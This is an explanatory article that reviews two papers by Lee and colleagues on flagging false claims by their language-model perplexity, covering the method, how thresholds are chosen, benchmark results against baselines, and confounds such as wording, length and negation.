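# Checking claims with language-model perplexity: Nayeon Lee and colleagues' papers of 2020 and 2021

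## What perplexity is and how the two papers use it to check a claim

Perplexity is a standard measure of how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. Researchers normally use it to evaluate models, but in June 2020 a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used it to check claims. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a language model given reliable evidence predicts false claims less well than true ones, so high perplexity can warn that a claim is false. A year later, *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a classifier with one adjustable number, which the researchers could set using as few as two labelled claims.

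Nayeon Lee and Yejin Bang are joint first authors of both papers, with Andrea Madotto and Pascale Fung as co-authors. Lee worked on fact-checking for her doctorate under Fung. The group thanked Madian Khabsa of Facebook AI for his help in 2020. The preprint of the second paper lists him as a fifth author, but the conference record of June 2021 lists only the original four.

Lee and her colleagues collected their medical claims in March 2020, the same month the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic (March 11). Researchers usually train misinformation classifiers on thousands of claims that people have already marked true or false, but nobody had such a collection for a disease only a few months old. Other systems rely on the speaker's track record or on how a post spreads, and there was too little of that data too. Cui and Lee (2020), at Pennsylvania State University, released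 an early labelled collection, *CoAID*, in the middle of the year. Even a later version, with material up to September, held only 28 false claims from websites, against 454 true ones.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define it in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice the units are tokens: whole words, or pieces of words where the word is rare. The perplexity of a text of *N* tokens is

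$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}\right)^{1/N}$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives each token after the ones before it. For a text of *N* tokens, this is the *N*th root of the inverse of the product of those probabilities. A text's probability shrinks as the text gets longer, so without the root, long sentences would generally score worse than short ones. A model that predicted each token with certainty would score 1, the lowest possible value.

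The 2020 preprint has a pair of numbers to try this on. After the words "5G communication transmits", a model primed with truthful text gives "information" a probability of 0.7 and "COVID-19" a probability of 0.0002. Suppose the sentence has three other tokens and the model gives each of them 0.5. (Those three values are invented for the arithmetic, which also treats "COVID-19" as a single token; GPT-2, the model in the preprint, splits it into several.) Then

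$$\left(\frac{1}{0.5^3\times 0.7}\right)^{1/4}\approx 1.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{1}{0.5^3\times 0.0002}\right)^{1/4}\approx 14.1$$

Changing one token out of four raised the score nearly eightfold. The same change would matter much less in a longer sentence. With nineteen other tokens at probability 0.5 instead of three, the two scores would be about 2.0 and 3.0.

Perplexity can also be read as a count of options. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a toy language of three colour words, each equally likely at every step, has a perplexity of 3. A perplexity of 14 therefore means that the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. Context lowers perplexity. On 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, a simple model that ignored context scored 962, one that used the preceding word scored 170, and one that used the two preceding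 words scored 109. Both papers supply evidence about a claim as context and depend on it to lower the perplexity of true claims more than that of false ones.

Researchers ordinarily use perplexity to compare several models on the same text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers should adopt it as a common measure of progress. The data that OpenAI published with his post cover 13 of its models on one fixed dataset, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The fact-checking papers instead keep the model fixed and vary the text. The formula allows this, but the differences between scores then reflect whatever makes one sentence more predictable than another, and truth is at best one of those things. The scores also depend on the model. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities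 from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, so a cut-off that suits one model may be useless for another.

### The hypothesis

Lee and colleagues hypothesized in 2020 that once a language model has relevant evidence about a set of claims, "the perplexity can serve as an indicator for falseness". They gave two reasons. First, a false statement tends to pair its subject with words that rarely accompany it in truthful writing, such as 5G with COVID-19. Second, the evidence a search finds for a true claim tends to share more terms and synonyms with that claim, which makes the claim easier to predict for a model with that evidence.

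The second reason matters most, and an example from the preprint shows how literally it applies. The claim that COVID-19 spreads mainly through respiratory droplets has a very low perplexity of 5.8. The best piece of evidence is a sentence from a scholarly article that says the same thing in nearly the same words. The next best begins "The main way that influenza viruses are spread" and goes on to mention respiratory droplets. This sentence is weak evidence about COVID-19, but a model trained on it will still predict the claim more easily because the two sentences have the same structure. The formula doesn't measure truth, so the method works to the extent that true claims sound more like reliable sources than false claims do.

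Before building the second version, Lee and colleagues tried the idea on six everyday claims, this time without evidence, relying only on what GPT-2 had retained from its training text. "5G network can spread diseases" scored 826.7 and "All dogs speak English fluently" 328.2, while a sentence about Beyoncé's fame scored 23.0 and one about Chicago being a US city 43.9. In the most telling pair, which differs by one word, "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" scored 96.7, and the version with "helps" in place of "prevents" scored 201.1. The other four claims differ in subject and phrasing as well as in truth, so they support the hypothesis less than they appear to.

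### The 2020 procedure: training on the evidence

For medical claims, the first version starts by searching CORD-19, a collection of more than 59,000 scholarly articles on coronaviruses. For claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact examined, it searches the background material PolitiFact's journalists gathered, without the paragraph in which they justified their verdict. The system picks ten sentences per claim using TF-IDF, which scores a sentence by the words it shares with the claim and gives far more weight to words that are rare in the collection, such as "chloroquine", than to common ones, such as "people".

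Four rules then remove bad evidence:

1. Quotations from low-credibility sources, such as internet memes and social-media posts, go out.
2. So does anything that the claim's own speaker said.
3. So does any sentence identical to the claim.
4. So do questions, which the authors found added noise without supporting or contradicting anything.

The sentences that these rules catch can repeat a claim's words without testing it. They would mislead a score based on wording, because a model trained on an exact copy of a false claim would predict that claim very well. One example in the preprint is a false claim that the virus had reached Mississippi and was airborne. Before filtering, the evidence included a sentence reporting that more than 5,000 people had shared a Facebook post with the same opening words. Filtering replaced it with a sentence noting that Mississippi appeared to have no confirmed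 cases as of March 3. The three best remaining sentences become the evidence used to check the claim.

Next comes the step that the authors call grounding. They took the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which has 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Its training text predates the pandemic, so whatever it picked up about COVID-19 had to come from the evidence. They pooled the evidence for the whole batch of claims, up to 426 sentences for the 142 medical claims, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the pool. Fine-tuning means further training: it adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

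$$\mathcal{L}(E)=-\sum_{j=1}^{|E|}\sum_{i}\log p_\theta(x_i^j\mid x_0^j,\dots,x_{i-1}^j)$$

where *E* is the pool and $x_i^j$ is the *i*th token of its *j*th sentence. A lower loss means that the model gives the evidence a higher probability. Neither the claims nor their labels enter into this step. It is also cheap. Five passes through the evidence worked best, and at 39 seconds a pass on one graphics card, that is a little over three minutes for the medical claims. The authors' explanation is that fewer passes left the evidence half-learned, and more passes tied the model too closely to its exact wording.

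Finally the fine-tuned model scores each claim, and any claim whose perplexity is above the threshold counts as False.

### The 2021 procedure: evidence in front of the claim

The second version does away with the training. Lee and colleagues place the evidence before the claim, run the two through an unmodified model as one continuous text, and compute perplexity over the claim alone. For evidence tokens $e_1,\dots,e_E$ and claim tokens $c_1,\dots,c_C$,

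$$\mathrm{PPL}(c\mid e)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{C}\frac{1}{p(c_i\mid e_1,\dots,e_E,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})}\right)^{1/C}$$

The evidence appears only to the right of the bar. It affects the probability of each claim token, but the product includes only the claim tokens' probabilities, and the degree of the root is the number of claim tokens. If the evidence tokens' probabilities were included, a claim would get a bad score just because its evidence was long or oddly written.

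In 2020, one model scored every claim in the batch after training on the evidence for all of them. A claim about vitamin C got its score partly from sentences that the search had found for claims about 5G, and adding fifty new claims to the batch would have changed every score. In 2021, a claim's score depends on the claim, its own evidence and a fixed model, so checking another claim takes one more run of the model and leaves the earlier scores unchanged. This makes the 2021 method much more convenient for anyone who wants to use such a score today.

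In the 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues also used ready-made evidence and studied only the judgement that follows, so they dropped the ten-sentence search and the four rules. For medical claims, they used the output of a question-answering system that had won a competition on the CORD-19 articles. For PolitiFact claims, they used the site's human-written justifications, which they had excluded in 2020 to avoid giving the model explicit verdicts. The two papers' PolitiFact results therefore come from slightly different tasks.

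The later paper replaced the preprint's labels, True and False, with Supported and Unsupported. A claim is Unsupported if the evidence refutes it or fails to back it, so a true claim with no evidence gets the same label as a false one. These labels fit the score better, since a low perplexity given some evidence is at most a sign that the evidence and the claim go together. They also make explicit a grouping that was implicit in the preprint, which labelled unverifiable claims, such as the prediction that the virus would die off in the spring, as False.

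Lee and colleagues also tried BERT, a model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. For BERT they used pseudo-perplexity, a measure from *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019). This method hides each token in turn, has the model predict it from the words on both sides, and averages the results in the same way. The product of these probabilities is not the probability of the sentence. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) later showed that the method also overrates rare words that the model splits into several tokens, which is a concern for text full of "COVID-19".

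### Where to put the threshold

Both versions give a claim a perplexity score, and someone has to choose the threshold that turns the score into a verdict. In 2020, Lee and colleagues called the best way to choose it an open question and suggested that users set it by how strict they want to be. They considered letting a false claim through the most dangerous kind of error. A lower threshold makes that error less common but flags more true claims.

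The 27 scored claims in the preprint's appendix show the trade. All are about COVID-19, and the wording here is shortened.

| False claim | Perplexity | True claim | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products shipped from overseas infect people | 556.2 | Not touching your face helps prevent it | 26.5 |
| Sunlight kills the virus | 385.0 | Aches, runny nose etc. are also common | 24.2 |
| Stay in while helicopters spray disinfectant | 201.6 | SARS was deadlier but less infectious | 21.5 |
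| Warm socks, mustard patches and goose fat treat it | 200.5 | Everyone is at risk | 18.0 |
| 5G helps it spread | 178.2 | It is different from SARS | 17.8 |
| Fish tank additive may treat it | 151.6 | Antibiotics do not kill the virus | 17.2 |
| Home remedies cure or prevent it | 146.2 | Some infected people have no symptoms | 10.4 |
| Steam and neem prevent it | 98.2 | There is no vaccine or specific antiviral | 8.4 |
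| Water and salt gargles eliminate it | 85.2 | The source of the virus is unknown | 8.1 |
| Drinking alcohol protects you | 69.7 | Incubation takes 1 to 14 days | 7.5 |
| Vitamin D pills could help prevent it | 54.7 | Other illnesses raise the risk | 6.3 |
| Ultraviolet lamps disinfect hands | 46.1 | Fever, tiredness and dry cough are most common | 6.0 |
| Extra vitamin C prevents it | 42.0 | Respiratory droplets are the main route | 5.8 |
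| | | It spreads from person to person | 3.4 |

A perplexity threshold of 20 catches all 13 false claims but wrongly flags 3 of the 14 true ones, which have perplexities of 21.5, 24.2 and 26.5. A threshold of 15 would flag 6 true claims, and a threshold of 24 would flag 2. Any threshold between 26.5 and 42.0 would classify all 27 claims correctly.

That gap is clean because the authors picked these claims to illustrate the pattern. They chose their thresholds by four-fold cross-validation, which splits the labelled claims into four parts and tests on each part in turn. The four thresholds for the medical claims were 15, 24, 17 and 20, all below the gap. If the other claims in the set had looked like the ones in the table, the thresholds should have been around 30, so presumably many of the false claims scored well under 42.

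Cross-validation needs labels, so the preprint is only partly right to call its method unsupervised. The language model never trains on a label, but the authors used labels to set the threshold and chose the number of fine-tuning passes by comparing results. The 2021 paper describes its use of labels more openly and presents it as a feature of the method. The authors draw 2, 10 or 50 labelled claims, try thresholds from 0 to 1000, keep the one that sorts the drawn claims best, and test it on the rest. They repeat this with three random draws.

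Two claims are very few for choosing a threshold. If one is Supported with a score of 20 and the other is Unsupported with a score of 90, every threshold between those scores separates them equally well, so the choice among them is arbitrary. The two claims may also have the same label, which happens in about 65% of random draws from the PolitiFact set, where 263 of the 340 claims are Unsupported. If both are Unsupported, even a threshold of 0, which labels every claim Unsupported, classifies them correctly.

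A user also can't assume that a threshold from an earlier experiment will work. A threshold of 20 does well on the appendix claims but would flag all six everyday claims from the 2021 paper, including the one about Beyoncé's fame. The 2020 model had been fine-tuned on hundreds of sentences about coronaviruses, which made that whole subject more predictable, whereas a plain GPT-2 scored the everyday claims without any evidence. Lee and colleagues also suggest sorting claims from highest to lowest perplexity and having human fact-checkers start at the top, which requires no threshold.

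## How well the method worked, and against what baseline

Lee and colleagues tested the method on three sets of claims. They built two of the sets early in the pandemic, and most of the claims in both are false. This makes the results easy to misread, because a rule that labels every claim false would get most of the claims in those two sets right.

### The three sets of claims

The COVID scientific set consists of common medical myths and established facts about the disease. Its labels come from Medical News Today, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization, and its evidence comes from the CORD-19 articles. Both versions of the set have 101 false claims, but the 2020 version has 41 true ones and the 2021 version has 71.

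Lee and colleagues warn that the truth of some of these claims may have changed since March 2020. For example, the claim that there is no vaccine is labelled true but is now false. Unverifiable myths are labelled false, so that label sometimes means only that health agencies had no support for a claim in the first weeks of the pandemic.

The PolitiFact set has 340 claims, 263 false and 77 true. Most are political, such as a claim that Texas had one of the country's lowest death rates per head. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-step scale. Lee and colleagues counted the lowest three ratings, up to "barely true", as false and the rest, from "half true" up, as true. The evidence comes from PolitiFact's own material.

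Lee and colleagues tested the method on FEVER, a dataset of claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, only in the 2021 paper. They used 3,333 Supported and 3,333 Unsupported claims, with evidence from the dataset. The evidence refutes half of the Unsupported claims and is insufficient to decide the other half.

### Accuracy, F1 and the majority baseline

Accuracy is the share of claims labeled correctly. The majority baseline gives every claim the most common label, so its accuracy on the PolitiFact set is 263/340, or 77.4%. It is useless for fact-checking because it never identifies a true claim.

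The F1 score makes that failure visible. For each class it combines precision *P* (the share of claims given a label that deserve it) with recall *R* (the share of claims deserving the label that get it):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The majority baseline, which labels every PolitiFact claim false, has a precision of 77.4% and a recall of 100% on the false class, for an F1 of 87.2%. Its F1 on the true class is 0, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 43.6%. A coin toss would score about 46%, so beating the majority baseline on macro-F1 is not much of an achievement by itself.

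### The 2020 results

Lee and colleagues compared the fine-tuned GPT-2 with four fact-checking classifiers trained on existing sets of labelled claims. One was the runner-up system from a FEVER competition. The other three were BERT models trained on LIAR, a collection of 12,800 PolitiFact claims from before the pandemic. Two of these were trained with the journalists' justifications, and one of the two also used details about the speaker. The third was trained with evidence that Lee and colleagues had searched for themselves. At test time, all four classifiers received the same evidence as GPT-2.

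Each cell gives accuracy, then macro-F1, in per cent. The preprint has no row for labelling every claim false, so those figures are calculated from the class counts.

| Method | COVID scientific set | PolitiFact set |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, GPT-2 | 75.4 / 69.8 | 74.4 / 58.8 |
| Calling everything false | 71.1 / 41.6 | 77.4 / 43.6 |
| Trained on FEVER | 64.8 / 58.1 | 46.6 / 37.9 |
| Trained on LIAR, searched evidence | 61.5 / 59.2 | 78.5 / 67.7 |
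| Trained on LIAR, justifications | 45.1 / 44.8 | 54.4 / 52.8 |
| Trained on LIAR, justifications and speaker | 42.3 / 41.1 | 80.3 / 66.8 |

On the medical claims, the perplexity method beats all four trained classifiers, but labelling every claim false also beats them on accuracy. The method is 4.3 points more accurate than that rule, a difference of about six claims out of 142. The standard error of an accuracy near 75% on a set this small is about 3.6 points, so the difference could well be due to chance. On the PolitiFact claims, the method gets about ten fewer right than the rule does.

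Lee and colleagues also report F1 on the false class alone, because the system is meant to catch false claims. The method scores 83.1% on the medical set and 84.2% on the PolitiFact set. A baseline that labels every claim false scores 83.1% and 87.2%.

The method makes a clear gain only in macro-F1, of 28 points on the medical set and 15 on the PolitiFact set. It recognises some true claims while still catching most of the false ones, but it is much worse at this on political claims. Its F1 on the true PolitiFact claims works out at about 33%, below the 37% that a rule calling every claim *true* would get.

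The comparison with the trained classifiers is also uneven, because only the perplexity method used labelled claims about COVID-19 to set the threshold for its verdicts. Four-fold cross-validation set each threshold using three quarters of the set, or about 106 labelled medical claims or 255 political ones. The choice of five passes through the evidence, the best-scoring of six settings, also depended on labels. A rival classifier might have improved too if its cut-off had been adjusted using the same labels.

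To show how many labels the perplexity method saves, Lee and colleagues retrained two of the LIAR classifiers on samples of different sizes and tested them on the PolitiFact set. With 10 or 100 training claims, both classifiers labelled everything true. With 500, both beat the perplexity method on macro-F1, but they needed all of the roughly 10,000 claims to beat it on accuracy. Lee and colleagues count this in the method's favour, although labelling every claim false also beats it on accuracy and needs no training claims.

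The preprint's most encouraging result came from filtering the evidence. The four filtering rules raised macro-F1 from 56.3% to 69.8% on the medical set and from 50.6% to about 59% on the PolitiFact set, while accuracy changed by less than a point on either. Without the filter, the method's macro-F1 was not far above that of a coin toss, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

### The 2021 results

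The second paper compares the method with the majority baseline and four fine-tuned models: BERT in two sizes, and the later models RoBERTa and XLNet. Each fine-tuned model was trained on the same few labelled claims used to set the perplexity threshold. The table shows the smallest GPT-2 next to whichever fine-tuned model had the best macro-F1. All figures are averages over three random draws, again with accuracy first and macro-F1 second.

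| Set | Majority baseline | GPT-2, 2 labels | Best fine-tuned, 2 labels | GPT-2, 50 labels | Best fine-tuned, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID scientific | 58.7 / 37.0 | 66.8 / 64.4 | 51.5 / 48.5 | 74.7 / 73.8 | 56.8 / 53.6 |
| PolitiFact | 77.4 / 43.6 | 62.6 / 53.6 | 57.7 / 44.4 | 73.6 / 59.9 | 73.1 / 45.3 |
| FEVER | 50.0 / 33.3 | 61.9 / 57.5 | 49.4 / 44.7 | 67.5 / 64.7 | 49.2 / 48.4 |

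The medical result is much stronger in 2021 than in 2020, although accuracy was about 75% in both years. Thirty more true claims lowered the majority baseline from 71.1% to 58.7%, so that accuracy beat it by 16 points instead of 4. The method needed only 50 labels to reach it.

On the PolitiFact set, GPT-2's accuracy is below the majority baseline at every number of labels. It is 62.6% with two labels, 71.2% with ten and 73.6% with fifty. Lee and colleagues nevertheless write that their classifiers beat all the majority baselines "across all tasks in all settings", which is true of GPT-2's macro-F1 but not of its accuracy.

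The fine-tuned models do badly, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the shortage of data. The training settings may also have contributed. With batches of 32 claims and at most ten passes, a model with two or ten examples gets no more than ten updates to its weights, and a model with fifty gets no more than twenty. That is very little training for a network with over 100 million parameters. The FEVER runner-up from the 2020 comparison did only slightly better, with 53.5% accuracy and 49.3% macro-F1, after Lee and colleagues retrained its final classifier on 50 FEVER claims.

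Larger versions of GPT-2 scored higher on two of the three sets. With 50 labels, going from 117 million parameters to 1.56 billion (GPT-2 XL) raised macro-F1 from 73.8% to 77.6% on the medical claims and from 64.7% to 71.7% on FEVER. On the PolitiFact claims, macro-F1 stayed at 59.9%.

### Taking the evidence away

If the method checks claims against evidence, it should fail when it has no evidence. Lee and colleagues tested this by having GPT-2 XL score the claims alone. These are the macro-F1 scores with 50 labels, next to the scores expected from a coin toss.

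| Set | With evidence | Without evidence | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID scientific | 77.6 | 70.2 | 50 |
| PolitiFact | 59.9 | 56.1 | 46 |
| FEVER | 71.7 | 47.6 | 50 |

Without evidence, the method's score on FEVER falls by 24 points, to about the level of guessing. (The paper's text gives the fall as about 15 points, but its table shows 24.) On the two COVID-19 sets, the method keeps roughly three quarters of its lead over guessing when the evidence is removed, so most of the signal there comes from the claim itself.

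Some of that signal may be general knowledge, for instance that goose fat isn't a medicine, but none of it can be knowledge of COVID-19, because GPT-2's training text predates the disease. Some of it is probably style, since rumours and health agencies' fact sheets are written differently. The preprint includes an example of style causing an error. A true PolitiFact claim about a company linked to Jared Kushner, written as an indignant social-media post with a misspelt name, got an extremely high perplexity.

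Evidence added less than four points on the PolitiFact set. This is surprising because the evidence for each claim in the 2021 paper was the journalist's own explanation of the rating, which comes close to giving the answer.

FEVER is the only dataset where the result depends on the evidence, and even there the score may reflect something simpler than support or refutation, such as whether the claim and evidence share a subject. When a claim is labelled as having too little information, its evidence can be about an entirely different subject. Zeng and Zubiaga (2022), in *Aggregating Pairwise Semantic Differences for Few-Shot Claim Veracity Classification*, give a FEVER example that pairs a claim about freckles with evidence about a Russian novelist. Such pairs are easy to spot. When Zeng and Zubiaga trained BERT-large on 50 examples of each of the three classes, it reached an F1 of 96% on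 claims with insufficient evidence but only 54% on contradicted ones.

The FEVER result does not prove that perplexity can detect a contradiction. On Lee and colleagues' version of FEVER, GPT-2 XL got 73.7% accuracy and 71.7% macro-F1. A method that rejected every claim with insufficient evidence and accepted all the others, including the refuted ones, would get 75.0% and 73.3%.

### Negated claims

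Lee and colleagues also ran a more direct test of contradiction. They negated each medical claim by changing its auxiliary verb ("is" to "is not", "can" to "can not", and the reverse), flipped its label and kept the evidence the same. For example, "5G helps COVID-19 spread" is Unsupported, so "5G does not help COVID-19 spread" becomes Supported. They tested the smallest GPT-2 on the original and negated claims together, using two labelled examples to set the threshold.

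Accuracy fell from 66.8% to 53.0%, and macro-F1 from 64.4% to 51.0%. Each claim appears in this set once with each label, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The paper points out that GPT-2 still beat the fine-tuned RoBERTa, but RoBERTa's accuracy was 46.8%, which is also no better than guessing.

Lee and colleagues are somewhat reassured that GPT-2 gives a claim and its negation different perplexities, with an average gap of 122 and a maximum of 2,800. Because these are absolute differences, they show that adding "not" changes the score, but not whether the false version tends to score higher. The near-chance accuracy suggests that the false version often does not score higher.

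The test is somewhat harsher than it should be, for two reasons. A threshold set from two labels is poor, and the paper gives no result for fifty labels. Some of the flipped labels are also doubtful, because evidence that doesn't address a claim doesn't address its negation either, so both should be Unsupported.

The same weakness had already appeared in the preprint, with ordinary claims. One of the false claims tested was that ibuprofen makes COVID-19 symptoms worse. The best evidence the search found was a sentence from a scholarly article saying that no current evidence indicated this. That sentence refutes the claim, but it also contains "ibuprofen worsens" and a close paraphrase of the rest, so the claim is easy to predict for a model that has just learned the sentence. Lee and colleagues list this as a typical error and suggest that future versions give extra weight to words such as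 "not".

### Ranking claims for human checkers

Ranking claims for human checkers, with the highest perplexity first, is a less demanding use of the score than giving verdicts. Lee and colleagues measured the ranking by precision at *k*, the share of Unsupported claims among the first *k*, and compared it with random orderings. The perplexity ranking had higher precision on all three sets, and on both COVID-19 sets its precision was above 80% for every *k* they tried.

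Whether 80% precision is good depends on how many of the claims were Unsupported. In the medical set 58.7% were, so 80% is a real improvement over random order. In the PolitiFact set 77.4% were, so a person who checked 50 claims in random order would find about 39 Unsupported ones, compared with 40 at a precision of 80%. The actual precision may have been well above 80% at some values of *k*, but the figure Lee and colleagues chose to highlight is barely better than random order. On FEVER, where half the claims are Unsupported, they report only that the ranking beat a random one.

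### An outside comparison

Zeng and Zubiaga, at Queen Mary University of London, compared the method with their own, SEED, on the same FEVER data. SEED uses a language model to turn the claim and the evidence into two lists of numbers, then takes the absolute difference at each position. It averages these differences over the labelled examples of each class. A new claim gets the label of the class whose average is nearest to its own differences.

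They drew between 2 and 100 labelled examples *per class*, so their "50-shot" result uses 100 labels, while Lee and colleagues' uses 50. Drawing by class also guarantees that the examples used to set the threshold include both classes. They repeated each test with ten random draws.

With BERT, the perplexity method was about 57% to 58% accurate whether it had 2 examples per class or 100. SEED with the same BERT models was no better with very few examples. It reached about 58% with 10 per class and between 62% and 63% with 50. SEED reached about 70% with a BERT model already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but that training used a large number of labelled sentence pairs.

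The perplexity results varied least from one draw of examples to the next, with a standard deviation of two points or less, against roughly five for plain SEED at 10 examples per class. Both this stability and the lack of improvement with more labels come from the method having only one number to set. A handful of examples is enough to set it about as well as possible, and more labels can't improve the score itself.

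The one-point difference between SEED and BERT perplexity at 10 examples per class is too small to mean much. According to PeerJ's *Review History*, a reviewer complained that the researchers had run no significance tests. The published version, *Aggregating pairwise semantic differences for few-shot claim verification*, added some, but they compare SEED only with fine-tuning, not with perplexity. SEED's lead over perplexity is convincing at 50 examples per class, where the gap is about five points and each method's results vary by less than one point.

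SEED's lead, however, is over the weaker form of the method. Lee and colleagues had already found that, with 50 labels on FEVER, BERT's pseudo-perplexity reached 57.4% accuracy and GPT-2's perplexity reached 67.5%. Zeng and Zubiaga used only BERT so that all the methods would share a model. The smallest GPT-2, about the size of the smaller BERT, scored higher with 50 labels than SEED did on plain BERT with 100. The two papers used different random draws, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of about five points.

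SEED has one clear advantage over the perplexity method because it can sort claims into supported, contradicted and undecided. A single perplexity threshold can only make two groups, so Zeng and Zubiaga left the perplexity method out of their three-way tests. In *MAPLE*, Zeng and Zubiaga (2024) report a new method that outperforms SEED on FEVER and on two other datasets, one of climate claims and one of scientific claims.

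## When false claims are easy to predict

In their 2020 preprint, *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, Lee and colleagues tested a narrower hypothesis than the title suggests, about a model that already had relevant evidence. The title's broader claim does hold for some simple, uniform statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and measured the probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B gave each one. Truth correlated with log probability at 0.85 for the statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about what Spanish words mean.

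They also tried the same templates with "not" inserted. The correlations became −0.63 and −0.89, so the false statements were now usually more probable than the true ones. The model still rates France as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". The two names go together whether the sentence affirms or denies the link, which probably also explains why GPT-2 did so badly on the negated medical claims.

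Unlike claims written from templates, real-world claims differ in more than truth. They also vary in wording, length, familiarity and authorship, and any of these can affect the score more than truth does.

### Odd wording

The true but indignant post that scored so badly in the preprint is about Oscar Health, an insurance company. Its author spelled the name "Helth" and finished with "Imagine that, profits over national safety". A model has little chance of predicting the misspelling because it is a rare string. The closing remark makes no checkable claim, but each of its tokens counts as much toward the score as the ones that identify the company's owner. Lee and colleagues left it to future work to separate perplexity as a measure of sentence quality from perplexity as a measure of falseness.

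Grammar may have affected their illustrative claims too. The true claim with the highest perplexity in the appendix, 26.5, is the ungrammatical "Avoid touching eyes, nose and mouth help prevent COVID-19". At least three of the 13 false claims are also ungrammatical, including the one about steam and neem, so part of their high perplexity may come from bad grammar rather than falsehood.

The separation is difficult because perplexity doesn't reliably measure sentence quality either. In a small set of machine-written texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexity, and a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. Wang, Deng and colleagues also found, in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022), that repetition lowers perplexity and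 that punctuation can change it a lot.

The easiest check is to correct the spelling, cut the commentary and score the claim again. If the score drops sharply while the factual content stays the same, the wording caused the high score. The same edits can make a false claim look more credible, so a checker who edits some claims this way should edit all of them.

### Length

In the earlier 5G example, one false word raised the perplexity of a 20-token sentence only from about 2.0 to 3.0. The false word was 3,500 times less probable than the true one (0.0002 against 0.7). In a text of *N* tokens, replacing the true word with the false one multiplies the perplexity by the *N*th root of 3,500, provided that the other tokens keep their probabilities.

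| Tokens in the text | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 4 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.09 |
| 500 | 1.02 |

In a 100-token text, ordinary variation in style is enough to hide the error. If the other 99 tokens each had a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.50, the perplexity would rise by 11%, more than the false word adds.

Wang and colleagues found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, and one likely reason is that the model has less context for each word. In an extreme example from *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022), putting a long string of nonsense words before a short sentence lowered the perplexity of the whole text from 17.21 to 5.85. The 2021 fact-checking formula doesn't count the tokens before the claim, but claims still vary in length. A single threshold will therefore tend to flag short true claims and pass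 long false ones. Plotting scores against token counts for some labelled claims would show this.

Another useful check is which tokens produce the score. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few decisive words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They put both sentences in a prompt that labelled one grammatical and the other ungrammatical, then swapped the sentences so that the labels were wrong. If a model is responding to the decisive words, the difference in perplexity between the two prompts should come from "herself" and "himself".

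In four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the decisive words mattered more than the others. However, in three of the four main tasks they explained at most about half of the difference, and part of the rest came from full stops. The figure of one half is partly due to the measure, which averages over the decisive words, so two words that together explained the entire difference would average only 50%. Prins and colleagues also used a simpler measure that adds the shares together, and again found that a model can pick the right version while much of the difference lies outside the decisive words.

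These tasks concern grammar, ambiguity and stereotypes, so they don't show how often the same thing happens with factual claims. But anyone who can see a model's token probabilities can check whether it happens with a particular claim. If most of the claim's perplexity comes from the word "Helth", the score isn't a reason to doubt what the claim says about who owns the company.

### Familiar and consistent falsehoods

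A language model learns to predict what people write, and people often write false things. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is probable given the model's training text. They wrote 817 questions meant to elicit such answers. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, for instance, GPT-3 answered that it can help.

In one of their tests, Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to ready-made true and false answers, which is close to a perplexity test without evidence. No model did significantly better than guessing, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. A larger model predicts its training text better, including the misconceptions in it. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, so the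 format of the questions didn't cause their worse results.

These models are long out of date. Lin and colleagues also wrote the questions to elicit false answers from models and discarded many that GPT-3 got right, so the result shows that models can assign high probability to false claims, but not how common such claims are. The COVID-19 data probably included few of them, because most of the myths were too new to be in GPT-2's training text.

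Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the effect of consistency by controlling the training text. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, every wrong solution had a random error. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

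$$\frac{p(c)}{p(c)+p(w_1)+\dots+p(w_k)}$$

Here *c* is the correct solution, and $w_1,\dots,w_k$ are all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced for that problem. For random errors, there are about 12 of these on average. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%, which means no preference.

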